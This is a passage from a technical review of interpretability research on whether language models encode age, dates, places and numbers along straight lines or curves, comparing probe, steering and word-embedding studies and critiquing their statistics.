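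The researchers reduced the activations to 64 principal components, averaged them by answer, and drew a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of short cubic pieces, through the 91 resulting centroids. The curve passes exactly through every centroid, and it follows the order of age because the researchers supplied that order.

They then built a second curve from the model's outputs. Each output is a list of 92 probabilities, one for each age from 10 to 100 and one for everything else. They averaged these lists by answer and measured the difference between two of them, p and q, by the Hellinger distance:

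d(p, q) = √(1 − Σ√(pᵢqᵢ)).

This measure is 0 for identical outputs and 1 for outputs with nothing in common. A spline through the averaged outputs gives the "behaviour manifold", or behaviour curve.

The main comparison is between distances along the two curves. Across all pairs of ages, the length of the activation curve between two ages had a correlation of 0.999 with the length of the behaviour curve between them. The correlation fell to 0.36 when straight-line distances between centroids replaced lengths along the activation curve.

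Length along the behaviour curve is different from the direct distance between two outputs. Suppose the model always gives 80% to the right age and 10% to each neighbouring age. The direct Hellinger distance is then 0.66 between outputs one year apart, 0.95 at two years, and 1 at three years or more, so the outputs for 42 and 45 differ as much as those for 42 and 90. Length along the curve keeps growing because it adds up many small steps, and for a model that answers accurately it is roughly a count of years. The 0.36 therefore means that straight-line distance between activations is only weakly related to difference in age. It doesn't measure how activation distance relates to direct differences in output.

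### What the 0.999 adds

Two lengths measured along the same ordering will nearly always correlate strongly. The distance from 20 to 60 includes the distance from 30 to 50, on both curves, and any unevenness in the single-year steps largely averages out over long stretches. If the n steps on each curve varied at random, independently of the other curve, with a standard deviation of c times the average step, the expected correlation would be about

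1 / (1 + 2.4c²/n).

With 90 steps and c = 0.5, which is very uneven, this is 0.993. With c = 0.2 it is 0.999.

The correlation can be high even if the activations aren't in order. Each age could have its own direction, at right angles to all the others, so that every centroid was equally far from every other. A curve drawn through the centroids in order of age would still have 90 steps of about the same length, and lengths along it would still correlate almost perfectly with the number of years. Wurgaft and colleagues addressed a related problem in some tasks with fewer values, where they added extra points between centroids. They left out pairs on the same stretch of curve because those pairs would inflate the correlation. They added no extra points for ages, and the overlap between long and short distances remains.

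The correlation of 0.999 means there is probably no large trend in step length on one curve that is missing from the other. If one curve had equal steps and the other spaced ages by their logarithm, the correlation for ages 10 to 100 would be about 0.90. Not every concept gives such a high value, as the correlation was 0.89 for months of the year, which form a loop of only 12 points. A more demanding test for age would correlate the lengths of the 90 single-year steps, to check whether the model's output changes more where the activation moves further.

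The correlation of 0.36 is more informative. On a straight line, straight-line distance and length along the curve are equal, so the correlation should be close to 1. Gentle bending hardly lowers it. If length along the behaviour curve is proportional to years, ages spread evenly around a half circle would give 0.99, and ages spread once around a full circle would still give 0.63. For a correlation of 0.36, the activations must either fold back on themselves repeatedly or have large parts specific to each age. The radius-5 helix from the earlier example gives about 0.37 for ages 10 to 100, because ages that share a last digit sit close together. Other shapes could give the same correlation, and noise in the centroids could also lower it, so this doesn't show that the activations form a helix.

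A linear probe might still decode age from these activations with a high R-squared. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a small network on images of a car in a valley, and a ridge probe recovered the car's position with an R-squared of about 0.95. Yet straight-line distances between the network's activations had a correlation of only 0.06 with distances along the behaviour curve. Wurgaft and colleagues don't report a probe score for age.

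### Steering from one age to another

Wurgaft and colleagues then changed the activations and observed how the output changed. They sampled up to 50 pairs of ages, moved the activation from the first age's centroid to the second's in 50 steps, and averaged the results over 16 prompts. Linear steering follows the straight line between the two centroids. Manifold steering follows the spline, so going from 36 to 91 takes the activation through the centroids for 37, 38 and so on.

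Under manifold steering, the most likely answer moved through the ages in order. Under linear steering, probability jumped between ages that were far apart, which the paper calls "teleportation". Near the middle of a linear path, words unrelated to the question sometimes became more likely than any age. Each path's score measured how far its outputs strayed from the behaviour curve, summing −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ) over the 50 steps, where p is the output and q is the nearest point on the curve. For age, the totals were 5.21 for manifold steering and 13.49 for linear steering. These totals imply a typical overlap per step of about 0.90 and 0.76, where 1 means identical.

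It is not very surprising that the model's answers move through the ages in order under manifold steering. Each centroid is an average of activations, taken only four layers from the end, that lead the model to give a particular age. Putting in the centroid for 60 should make the model answer 60 even if the centroids form an unordered cloud. To test the curve itself, one could fit the spline to every second age, then check whether the points between them on the curve produce the missing ages.

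The failure of linear steering is better evidence about the shape of the encoding. According to Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, steering in a straight line succeeds when the concept lies on a straight line. If age were encoded on a straight line with even spacing, the point halfway between the centroids for 36 and 90 would be the activation for 63. In the experiment, steering to the halfway point often gave an unnatural result.

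Manifold steering replaced only the 64 principal components of each prompt's activation, whereas linear steering replaced all 4,096 numbers. Some of the damage from linear steering may therefore come from replacing more of the activation, not from following a straight path. Steering in a straight line within the same 64 components would separate the two effects.

They also ran the experiment in reverse. They chose a path along the behaviour curve, started from a straight path between activations, and adjusted it until the model's outputs followed the chosen path as closely as possible. If the geometry of the activations governs the output, the adjusted path should bend towards the activation curve. They measured this with another R-squared, calculated by dividing the squared distance from the path to the nearest points on the activation curve by the path's own variance, then subtracting the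 result from one. For age, the adjusted path scored 0.47 and a straight path scored 0.24.

| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of values | 7 | 12 | 24 | 91 |
| Correlation with behaviour curve, along activation curve | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Correlation with behaviour curve, straight line | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Departure from natural outputs, manifold steering | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
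| Departure from natural outputs, linear steering | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |
| R-squared of adjusted path | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| R-squared of straight path | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

The reverse experiment gave its weakest result for age, possibly because the adjusted path had only ten control points. If the activations partly repeat every ten years, a path from 36 to 91 would have to circle more than five times, too many for ten points to follow well. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

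### A line in one study and a bent curve in the other

The two studies differ in almost every respect except the model.

| | Bhalla and colleagues | Wurgaft and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Stated in the sentence | Answer to a sum, not yet given |
| Token | Full stop after the age | Last token before the answer |
| Layer | 19 | 28 |
| Prompts per age | 1 | 9 or 10 |
| Reported shape | "Line" | Open curve |
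| Evidence on straightness | None reported | Correlation of 0.36 for straight-line distances |

Part of the disagreement may be over the word "linear". Bhalla and colleagues write that open-ended numerical concepts have a "linear topology", and they seem to mean "linear" in the topological sense. Topology ignores bending and stretching, so any curve with two ends counts as a line. In that sense, age could lie on a badly bent curve and the studies wouldn't conflict. But their table lists calendar years as a helix, which also has two ends, so its labels aren't purely topological. They may have meant that the plot for age showed no coils.

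The other explanations are plausible but untested. The shape may change between layers 19 and 28. It may also depend on the token, since the activation at the full stop only has to hold information that attention has copied from earlier tokens, while the model uses the activation just before an answer to produce that answer.

The difference in task may matter most. After "They are 42 years old.", the model is predicting how the next sentence starts, and a rough estimate of the age may be enough. After "Bob is", it has to score 42 above both 41 and 43. Activations on a single ray from the origin can't do this, because the same number would always get the highest score. Llama scores each possible answer with a separate row of its output matrix, so by layer 28 the activations may be moving towards separate rows. This would push the activations for neighbouring ages apart and weaken the link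 between distance and years.

Layer, token and task all changed together, so the published results don't show which of them is responsible. It would take fairly little compute to run both kinds of prompt through every layer and calculate the same score for each, such as encoding R-squared on the centroids.

### The age of a chatbot's user

Work on the age that a chatbot infers for its user goes back to Chen and colleagues, who in 2024 used probes to classify users of Llama 2 Chat 13B as children, adolescents, adults or older adults. They trained a separate logistic probe to distinguish each bracket from the other three. This produced four directions, and nothing in the training required them to be in order of age.

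They also steered the model along the directions, shifting its activations at layers 20 to 29 towards "adolescent" or "older adult" while it answered 30 questions. They then asked GPT-4 which answer suited which user. With probes trained at the end of the user's last message, GPT-4 matched all 30 pairs correctly. With probes trained after "I think the age of this user is", it matched 90%, even though those probes were slightly better at reading age (0.98 against 0.96).

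The wording of the conversations could account for almost all of the reading probes' accuracy. Garg's text-only baseline, a classifier given only short sequences of words and characters, scored between 0.92 and 0.98 across the four attributes that Chen and colleagues had studied. For age, the reading probe closed only about a tenth of the gap between this baseline and a perfect score. The control probes, which steered the model better, did worse than the baseline on every attribute. Garg concludes that the accuracies don't establish whether the model has an internal representation of its user. This criticism does not directly affect the steering results, which are separate evidence.

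In a follow-up, *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues report linear directions for age and three other attributes in several open-weight chatbots. They also found signs that these directions influence the chatbots' responses, using causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an input's effect passes through a particular internal state. Informal replications on a small Llama 3.2 model kept the original four age brackets.

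None of this can show that the model encodes age on a number line, however accurate the probes are. If the four brackets sat at the corners of a tetrahedron, each equally far from the other three, the probes could separate them perfectly, although "child" would be no closer to "adolescent" than to "older adult". Comparing the four probes' scores could also sort users perfectly if the brackets lay along a straight line, even in the wrong order.

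The probes' mistakes would be slightly more informative. If the probes mostly confused neighbouring brackets, this would suggest some kind of order, but that order might come from the text. When GPT-4 labelled the same conversations, it agreed with the intended bracket 88% of the time, and most disagreements were between the child and adolescent brackets or between the adult and older adult brackets. No pattern among four brackets could show equal steps from year to year.

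A better experiment would use exact ages. For example, one could train a probe only on users under 18 and over 64, then check whether its output rises steadily for users aged 20, 30, 40 and so on.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, similarly trained probes on four models to distinguish users who were male or female, Black or White, and rich or poor. Users stated these attributes in the training conversations, which also mentioned other people with different attributes so that the probes would have to track the user. In the three larger models, the probes separated the groups almost perfectly, with an area under the curve above 0.98 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

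They then applied the same probes to users who mentioned only their occupation. The gender score rose with the share of women in the occupation, with rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.87 in those three models. Class scores correlated less strongly with wages, at 0.40 to 0.70. So a probe trained on two groups can give graded scores.

They did not include age, and applying the method to age would raise another problem. A nurse's score on the gender direction probably reflects how likely the user is to be a woman. A score halfway between "young" and "old" could similarly reflect uncertainty about whether the user is 20 or 70, or it could mean that the model estimates the user's age at about 45. Conversations with strong evidence that the user is middle-aged would help distinguish these interpretations.

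### Age in word embeddings

The clearest published case of age following a curve rather than a single direction comes from word embeddings. *The Echoes of the 'I'* (Smirnov, 2024) used 62.7 million posts by 913,230 users of VK, a Russian social network where profiles give age and gender. Smirnov replaced every "I" with a token for the author's gender and age, so that a 20-year-old woman's "I" became a different word from a 50-year-old man's. He then trained 100-dimensional embeddings on the altered posts and ran PCA on the vectors for these new words.

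The first component separated men from women, with a correlation of 0.986. Smirnov expected the second to follow age, but it did so only for younger authors, with a rank correlation of 0.965. For older authors, age appeared on the third component, at 0.928. The path turned at about age 25 or 26, which Smirnov suggests might reflect the move from university to work.

Projecting these vectors onto the first component alone would suggest that they barely encode age, and using only the second would miss most of the variation among older authors. PCA makes the components uncorrelated across the whole set of vectors. If position rose steadily with age on both the second and third components, the two would be correlated, so the path must level off or turn back on at least one of them.

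The theory of Karkada and colleagues also predicts an arc for embeddings of words on a scale with two ends, and the horseshoe effect produces arcs from many kinds of ordered data. The bend could therefore appear without any sudden change in how people write at 25. The age here is also the writer's own, which affects the vocabulary of the whole post, from exams to grandchildren, whereas a model that reads "They are 42 years old" can infer the age only from the numeral.

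## Evidence from dates and places

Researchers have tested dates and places more thoroughly than ages, and much of that work builds on an October 2023 study by Gurnee and Tegmark. They reported that linear probes could recover where places are, and when people died or works came out, from the activations of Llama 2. Unlike the sentence "They are 42 years old.", the name "Cleopatra" contains no number, so a probe can't succeed by reading a numeral. It could still succeed by using other information that correlates with the date, and most of the later dispute is about this possibility.

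### Six sets of names

Gurnee and Tegmark compiled three lists of places and three of dated names. The place lists covered the world, the mainland United States and New York City, and included lakes, colleges and railway stations as well as cities. The dated lists were one of historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, one of songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, and one of New York Times headlines from 2010 to 2020. For each list, they trained ridge probes on Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The table gives R-squared on held-out names for probes at the layer 60% of the way through each model.

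| Dataset | Names | Linear, 7B | Linear, 70B | Nonlinear, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

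Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. It also rose with model size, and the Llama models did much better than the Pythia models. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion. Scores were lowest for places in New York City, probably because few people write about its individual schools and bridges.

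The nonlinear probe, a small network with 256 neurons, never gained more than 0.02 over the linear one and sometimes did worse. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as strong evidence that the models represent space and time linearly, or at least in a form that a linear function can decode. The weaker conclusion is safer, because a gain this small is also compatible with a strongly curved encoding. On the half circle of ages described earlier, a linear probe scores 0.985, so even a perfect nonlinear probe could gain only 0.015.

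As with age, R-squared depends on the range of dates. If release dates are spread evenly over 70 years, an R-squared of 0.885 means a typical error of about seven years. If headlines are spread evenly over 11 years, 0.746 means a typical error of about 1.6 years, so the headline probe has the smaller error despite its lower R-squared.

Gurnee and Tegmark also checked whether the wording before a name matters. Prompting for the latitude and longitude of a place, or the release date of a book, made almost no difference to the scores. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered them considerably, and writing the name in capitals lowered them somewhat less. The model therefore seems to retrieve the location or date when it processes the name, even without a prompt for it.

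### Countries and centuries

As noted earlier, the model may know only which country each place is in, with the probe supplying the map. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving out whole countries, states, centuries, decades or years when they trained the probes. They measured the proximity error, which is the share of other names whose predicted position is closer to the true location than the prediction for the name itself. Random guessing gives 0.5. These are the results for the 70B model:

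| Dataset | What they left out | Usual error | Error when left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | One country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | One state | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | One borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | One century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | One decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | One year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The probe still predicted dates well when a century was left out of its training data. If each century had its own direction, unrelated to the others, the probe would have no basis for predicting dates in the missing one. For places, the error more than doubled when a country was left out. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the centre of the map but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has learned its own geometry, which the probe has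 to convert into human coordinates. They accept that it doesn't rule out a hierarchy of yes-or-no features that cross national borders, such as "in Scandinavia" or "in the tropics".

They ran a similar test by leaving out one type of name at a time, such as all the lakes. The probes mostly still worked on the missing type. The main exception was entertainment, where the error in the 70B model rose from 0.159 to 0.271. Even there, the probes ranked dates fairly accurately, so their predictions were probably off by a roughly constant amount.

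Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, ordered texts by date without training a probe. They took the vectors that commercial embedding models output for whole texts, subtracted the vectors of a few early texts from those of a few late ones, and ranked the remaining texts by their cosine similarity to the difference. This put texts such as State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019 in fairly accurate order. The method has no weights to fit, so it can't memorise a date for each period. But the ranking could reflect changes in the speeches' topics and vocabulary over those three decades.

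### What word associations can explain

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, makes the strongest case that associations between words explain much of the result. He reran the probes on Gurnee and Tegmark's world places and historical figures, but replaced Llama's activations with static word embeddings, which ignore context. Averaging the vectors of the words in a name gave an R-squared of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death.

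An average of word vectors is the same for two people with the same name, so Barenholtz also tried vectors for individual Wikipedia articles. The table compares both kinds of vector on the names that have an article vector. "Order within groups" is the correlation between predictions and true values after subtracting the average for each country or century.

| | GloVe word vectors | Article vectors | Pythia 2.8B | Llama 2 7B |
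|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-squared, latitude | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| R-squared, longitude | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Median error, km | 3,480 | 2,448 | 1,192 | 758 |
| Order within countries, latitude | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| R-squared, year of death | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Median error, years | 175 | 109 | 124 | 84 |
| Order within centuries | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

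The article vectors match Llama on year of death, but they have an advantage because the researcher chooses the article for the right person, while Llama has to identify the person from the name. Llama is clearly better on places. Its median error is 758 km, against 2,448 km for the article vectors, which is a larger difference than one would expect from the R-squared values.

Barenholtz also finds that nearly all the R-squared comes from coarse sorting. A prediction based only on the correct country would score 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, and one based only on the correct century would score 0.996 for year of death. Llama barely orders people within a century. The earlier age example had the same weakness, since a probe that recovered only the tens digit scored 0.99.

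Scores within countries are low partly because a probe is trained to minimize total error, and getting the country right reduces that error far more than getting the town right. When Barenholtz removed everything in Llama's activations that country labels could linearly predict, R-squared fell to about zero. But a new probe trained on what was left ordered places within countries better than before, with a correlation of 0.55 for latitude. Llama's activations therefore contain more local geography than an ordinary probe extracts. The same procedure gave a correlation of only 0.13 for people within centuries.

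The works released from 1950 to 2020, which Barenholtz didn't analyse, span only 70 years, so sorting them by century can't explain an R-squared of 0.885. Sorting by decade could, because the correct decade alone would give 0.98 if the dates were evenly spread. The small increase in error when a decade is missing suggests that the decades are at least in order, though neighbouring decades also share vocabulary.

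He then left out whole continents. Probes on every set of vectors, including Llama's, predicted the missing continent's coordinates worse than guessing the mean. When he left out blocks of one or more centuries, the probes reached an R-squared of 0.19 on Llama's vectors and fell below zero on the word vectors. This is a demanding test, since a probe trained without the Americas must extrapolate across an ocean. A linear probe would fail it if the model had no map or if its map were accurate but curved.

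Associations and maps may not be completely separable. Karkada and colleagues' theory, described earlier, is that word vectors learned only from which words occur together can contain coordinates that a linear probe recovers, so a model could build a usable map from co-occurrence alone. Barenholtz claims that decoding accuracy can't establish that language models have anything beyond associations, though he doesn't deny that they have such maps. He recommends reporting static word vectors as a baseline for every probe.

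Untrained models are another useful baseline, and can also score surprisingly high. In *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), a ridge probe recovered the coordinates of held-out Manhattan intersections with an R-squared of 0.988. The same probe on a model with random weights reached 0.534 for latitude and 0.474 for longitude, so the 0.988 can't be attributed entirely to training.

### Individual neurons

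A probe can also succeed by reading information that the model never uses. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledged this and looked for signs of use in single neurons. A neuron in a feed-forward layer has input weights, which determine what it responds to, and output weights, which determine what it adds to the residual stream. They searched for neurons whose input or output weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe. Some of these neurons tracked location or date fairly well across several types of name. One in layer 19 of the 7B model had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of works.

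They then fixed this neuron at a range of values while the model completed sentences saying that a famous song, film or book "was written in 19". Changing that one value changed the predicted decade in all three cases. They repeated the test on nine other neurons from the same layer for comparison.

The researchers also set four neurons to zero, one at a time, and listed the ten positions in a set of Wikipedia articles where the model's predictions worsened most. For one space neuron, these were mostly in descriptions of climates, and for another they were often in phrases such as "one of the oldest cities in", where the next word was "Europe". For the time neurons, they were mostly in titles of songs and albums. This fits a neuron that helps the model choose titles from the right period, but the articles were about places and entertainment to begin with, and ten extreme cases are weak evidence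 of what a neuron usually does. The experiments are good evidence that the model uses some neurons related to time and place, but they don't show that it uses the probe's whole direction, or that equal steps along that direction mean equal numbers of years.

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, intervened on the spatial representations in two smaller models, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), a philosophy paper, describes the method. Chen and colleagues moved a city's activation towards or away from the position that the probe implied for its true coordinates, then asked the model which country the city was in. Moving it away clearly made the answers worse, while moving it towards the correct position helped only slightly. The small improvement is arguably more informative,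 since moving an activation away could harm the answer for reasons unrelated to geography. The philosophy paper argues that they should have measured changes in the probability of a given answer instead of scoring answers against the true country, because a model can have a mistaken map and still use it.

### Learning which functions of a date are readable

Gurnee and Tegmark chose in advance to look for the year, the latitude and the longitude. In May 2026, Modell returned to two of their datasets and used the Manifold Probe, introduced in the section on R-squared, to find which functions of the date or location a linear probe can read.

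In the first stage, the method looks for a function f of the date z and a set of probe weights w that agree as closely as possible. It minimises

Σ(f(zᵢ) − w · hᵢ − b)² + λ₁‖w‖² + λ₂∫f″(z)² dz,

where hᵢ is the activation for a name with date zᵢ. The penalties keep the weights small and the function smooth. The function must also have mean 0 and variance 1, since otherwise f = 0 would be a perfect but useless solution. Once the method has found the best function, it looks for the next best one that is uncorrelated with it, and so on. For dates, each function is built from short cubic pieces, so it can take almost any smooth shape.

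The second stage finds the direction uₖ that encodes each function, which gives the estimated curve:

φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

If dates lay on a straight, evenly spaced line, a linear probe could recover the year but no other function of it. If a probe can recover other functions too, that is evidence that the line bends. The same test could distinguish a line from a curve for age.

Modell applied it to Llama 2 7B, using 29,503 works from 1950 to 2020 and 17,381 places in the mainland United States, with half of each held out. At every layer, the most readable function of time was very close to the year itself, and its R-squared was nearly the same as that of an ordinary probe for the year. So the year, which Gurnee and Tegmark had assumed as their target, was close to the best choice. For places, the most readable function scored higher than either latitude or longitude.

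Many other functions were also readable. Modell rotated the top five time functions so that each was close to zero over most of the range, which leaves the space they span unchanged. The rotated functions roughly separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s, with R-squared values between 0.34 and 0.44 on held-out works. After the same rotation, many of the top 32 location functions picked out single US states.

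This resembles a conjecture Gurnee and Tegmark made in 2023, that the model represents each place or date as a mixture of nearby reference points at several scales. The decades need not be separate clusters, because a linear function can also pick out one stretch of a smooth curve if the curve bends through enough dimensions. The method assumes a work's date is independent of everything else about it, but musical styles, artists and technology all change with time, so some of the extra functions may come from them.

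Modell then used the curve to steer the model. He took 1,400 works, 200 from each decade, and had the model complete a sentence about each one's release date. For every target year from 1950 to 2019 or 2020, he added 100 × φ(z) to the activation at the last token of the title, one layer at a time. He measured the probability the model gave to years within two of the target. This probability peaked at layer 8 or 14, depending on when the work came out. It dropped sharply after layer 15, and by layer 20 steering had no effect, presumably because later tokens had already picked up the date. The model still answered with a year in nearly all cases, except when the target was in the 1950s.

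The steering is evidence that Llama uses something on or near this curve to give release dates, but it is weaker evidence for the curve's exact shape. The method already fits φ(z) in the units of the activations, so multiplying it by 100 moves the activation far beyond the natural range. Modell also doesn't compare the results with steering along the year direction u₁ alone, which would show whether the bends matter. Other researchers have patched people's birth years, an approach discussed later with other tests of use.

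### Stars on a sphere

Some things that have two coordinates can't be represented accurately on a flat map. For example, astronomers locate a star by its declination, which is like latitude, and its right ascension, which is like longitude and runs from 0 to 360 degrees. On a flat chart, stars at 1 and 359 degrees of right ascension are at opposite edges, although they may be close together in the sky.

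In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) tested how seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters represent the sky. They put 188 objects (85 bright stars, the 88 constellations and 15 others, such as galaxies) into 25 prompts like "the closest constellation to X is". They reduced the last token's activations to the top eight principal components and used linear regression to predict each object's position on a sphere in three dimensions, leaving that object out of the fit. In all but one model, the best layers gave an R-squared of 0.65 to 0.85 and a median error of 12 to 21 degrees, about the radius of a typical constellation. Chance is unlikely to explain these results, since fitting eight components to 188 shuffled positions would give an R-squared of about 0.04 even without leaving any object out.

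The coordinates of a sphere and of a flat chart are strongly correlated, so a good fit to the sphere doesn't rule out the chart. Berdnikov and Liokumovich therefore asked which coordinates account for the distances between objects. They modelled the squared distance between the activations vᵢ and vⱼ of two objects as a weighted sum over coordinates c:

‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖² ≈ Σ β_c (cᵢ − cⱼ)².

The sum included the sphere's three coordinates and the chart's two. Declination is almost the same as one of the sphere's coordinates, so the regression can't separate the two. Right ascension is specific to the chart, and its weight was zero or negative, while the sphere's other two coordinates had clearly positive weights. This is good evidence against a flat chart, at least within the top eight components.

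The probe here is still linear, and it succeeds because its targets are points on a sphere. With other targets, it would have been misleading. As an earlier section showed, a linear probe for the angle on a perfect circle has an R-squared of 0.61, which a researcher could easily mistake for a sign of a noisy straight line.

The same ambiguity affects Gurnee and Tegmark's map, which Berdnikov and Liokumovich describe as flat. Suppose a model placed cities around a ring by longitude. Few places lie in the Pacific, so most longitudes fall between −125 degrees, just off the American west coast, and 150 degrees, near Sydney. If longitudes were spread evenly over that range, a linear probe on the ring would reach an R-squared of 0.90, about the same as for Llama 2 7B. Decoding scores therefore can't show whether Llama's map is flat or wraps around.

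The sky result depended heavily on the prompt. With general prompts such as "X was named after", the top eight components contained almost no information about position. It is also unclear what the models use the sphere for. When Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked the models that can reason before answering for coordinates, those models located most stars and other non-constellation objects to within one degree, far more precisely than the sphere would allow. gpt-oss-120b, the exception among the seven models, located over 70% of objects that accurately even though its activations showed little sign of a sphere.

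### Straighter calendars and better answers

If encoding time on a straight line is useful, models that do so should reason better about dates. Bhatia, Isa and colleagues tested this in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (March 2026). They translated 750 English questions into German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa and wrote the dates in four formats per language, which made 15,000 questions. The questions covered adding and subtracting dates, converting between time zones, and deciding whether an event came before or after a date.

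They define "temporal linearity" as the R-squared of a linear probe that predicts the year, month or day from the model's activations, using years from 1990 to 2024. This is decoding R-squared, which doesn't measure how straight the path is. The probe could overfit with only 35 years of data, and their definition doesn't specify held-out years. The narrow range also makes a gentle curve hard to distinguish from a line.

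Across models, overall linearity was correlated with accuracy to very different degrees:

| Language | Correlation of linearity with accuracy |
|---|---|
| English | 0.77 |
| Chinese | 0.75 |
| German | 0.44 |
| Arabic | 0.34 |
| Hausa | 0.10 |

The correlations were generally strongest for the year, especially in English and Chinese. Those for months and days were weaker and varied more between languages. In Arabic and Hausa, how the tokenizer split dates was a better predictor. The more it broke them up, the worse models did at date arithmetic, with correlations of −0.89 and −0.97. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that the geometry matters only once a model has access to the parts of a date.

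A regression on 285,000 answers from 19 models compared the two explanations directly, adjusting for question difficulty and each model's general ability. Linearity was the stronger predictor in English, German and Chinese, and fragmentation was stronger in Arabic and Hausa. The number of answers makes these results look more precise than they are. Linearity varies by model and language, not by answer, so the regression has at most a few hundred distinct values of it. With 19 models, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.49 to 0.91, and the interval for 0.44 just includes zero.

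Accuracy may also depend on more than reasoning about dates. Qwen 3 14B averaged 17% and the smaller Qwen 3 4B averaged 42%, which suggests that some models did poorly when told to give only a final answer.

Even a precise correlation wouldn't show that linearity causes better answers, and Bhatia and colleagues say that their analysis is correlational. A model that has read more text about dates might have both a more linear encoding and better answers, without using the encoding to produce the answers. An intervention, such as making the encoding less linear in one model and checking whether it makes more mistakes with dates but not with other questions, would be more informative.

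Some evidence suggests that training data could be such a common cause. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied about two dozen factual relations, such as which instrument a musician plays. They used a single linear map, o ≈ Ws + b, to approximate how the model gets from the subject's activation s to the answer's activation o. They then tested whether editing the subject with this map would change the answer, for example from "trumpet" to "guitar" for Miles Davis. The success rate correlated at 0.82 with the logarithm of how often the subject and answer occur together in the training data, and at 0.74 with the model's accuracy.

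The edits worked more than 90% of the time once the pairs in a relation had occurred together, on average, about 1,100 times for GPT-J, 2,000 for OLMo 7B and 4,400 for the smaller OLMo 1B. In the OLMo models, whose training Merullo and colleagues could follow, it didn't matter how early in training the model reached this threshold. Accuracy doesn't always require a linear map. Stars and their constellations occurred together only about 21 times on average, and the edits worked only 44% of the time, but OLMo 7B still named the right constellation 84% of the time.

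"Linear" means something different here, because a linear map can connect subjects to answers even if the answers don't lie on a line. The thresholds may therefore not apply to a quantity such as age. But frequency could still affect an age line, since people write about 30-year-olds far more often than about 97-year-olds, and a probe that fits well overall could be much less accurate at rare ages.

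## Evidence from numerals

A probe that reads an age from "They are 42 years old." may be responding only to the number. Researchers know much more about how models represent numbers than about how they represent ages. They have proposed that models place numbers along a line by value, along a line by the logarithm of the value, on a separate circle for each decimal digit, or on a helix.

### 39, 40 and 49 under the four accounts

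The accounts differ on which numbers are close together. In the table, the digit code uses two circles of radius 1, one for the tens digit and one for the ones digit. The helix is the radius-5 example from earlier. The rows use different units, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Code | 39 to 40 | 40 to 49 | 39 to 49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Natural logarithm | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
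| One circle per digit | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Helix | 3.09 | 3.22 | 1.00 |

The numbers 39 and 40 are next to each other when ordered by value or logarithm. In the digit code, they are further apart than 40 and 49, which share a 4, or 39 and 49, which share a 9, because they have no digit in common. On the helix, 39 and 49 are closest because they are at the same point on the circle.

The digit code is also the only one where the step from 39 to 40 is much longer than the step from 41 to 42. A researcher with a centroid for every age could check for longer steps at 30, 40, 50 and so on.

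### A linear probe for the logarithm

*Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024) is an early paper and the best-known case for the linear account. Zhu, Dai and Sui gave Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B addition problems with numbers of 2 to 10 digits, 1,000 problems for each length. They trained ridge probes on the activation at each number's last digit. R-squared was high at every layer, and small neural network probes did no better than the linear ones.

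The probes in "Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly" predicted log₂(x) rather than x, because the raw values covered too wide a range for a stable fit. Their high R-squared is weak evidence that the activations encode more than a number's length. The numbers have 2 to 10 digits, and those of the same length differ by less than a factor of ten, so the number of digits alone would predict log₂(x) with an R-squared of about 0.99. Zhu and colleagues also trained a control probe to predict a random number of the same length. It did worse than the probe trained on the real numbers, so the activations do contain information beyond length. However, fewer than half the predictions at any layer came within 1% of the true number.

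The researchers also tried to change Mistral's answers by pushing its activations along the probe's direction at six consecutive layers while it added four-digit numbers. The answer rose in 73% of cases. In one example, the answer to 2936 + 3519 went from 6455 to 12515. This is good evidence that the direction affects the output, but it doesn't show that equal pushes add equal amounts to the answer, because any larger answer counted as a success.

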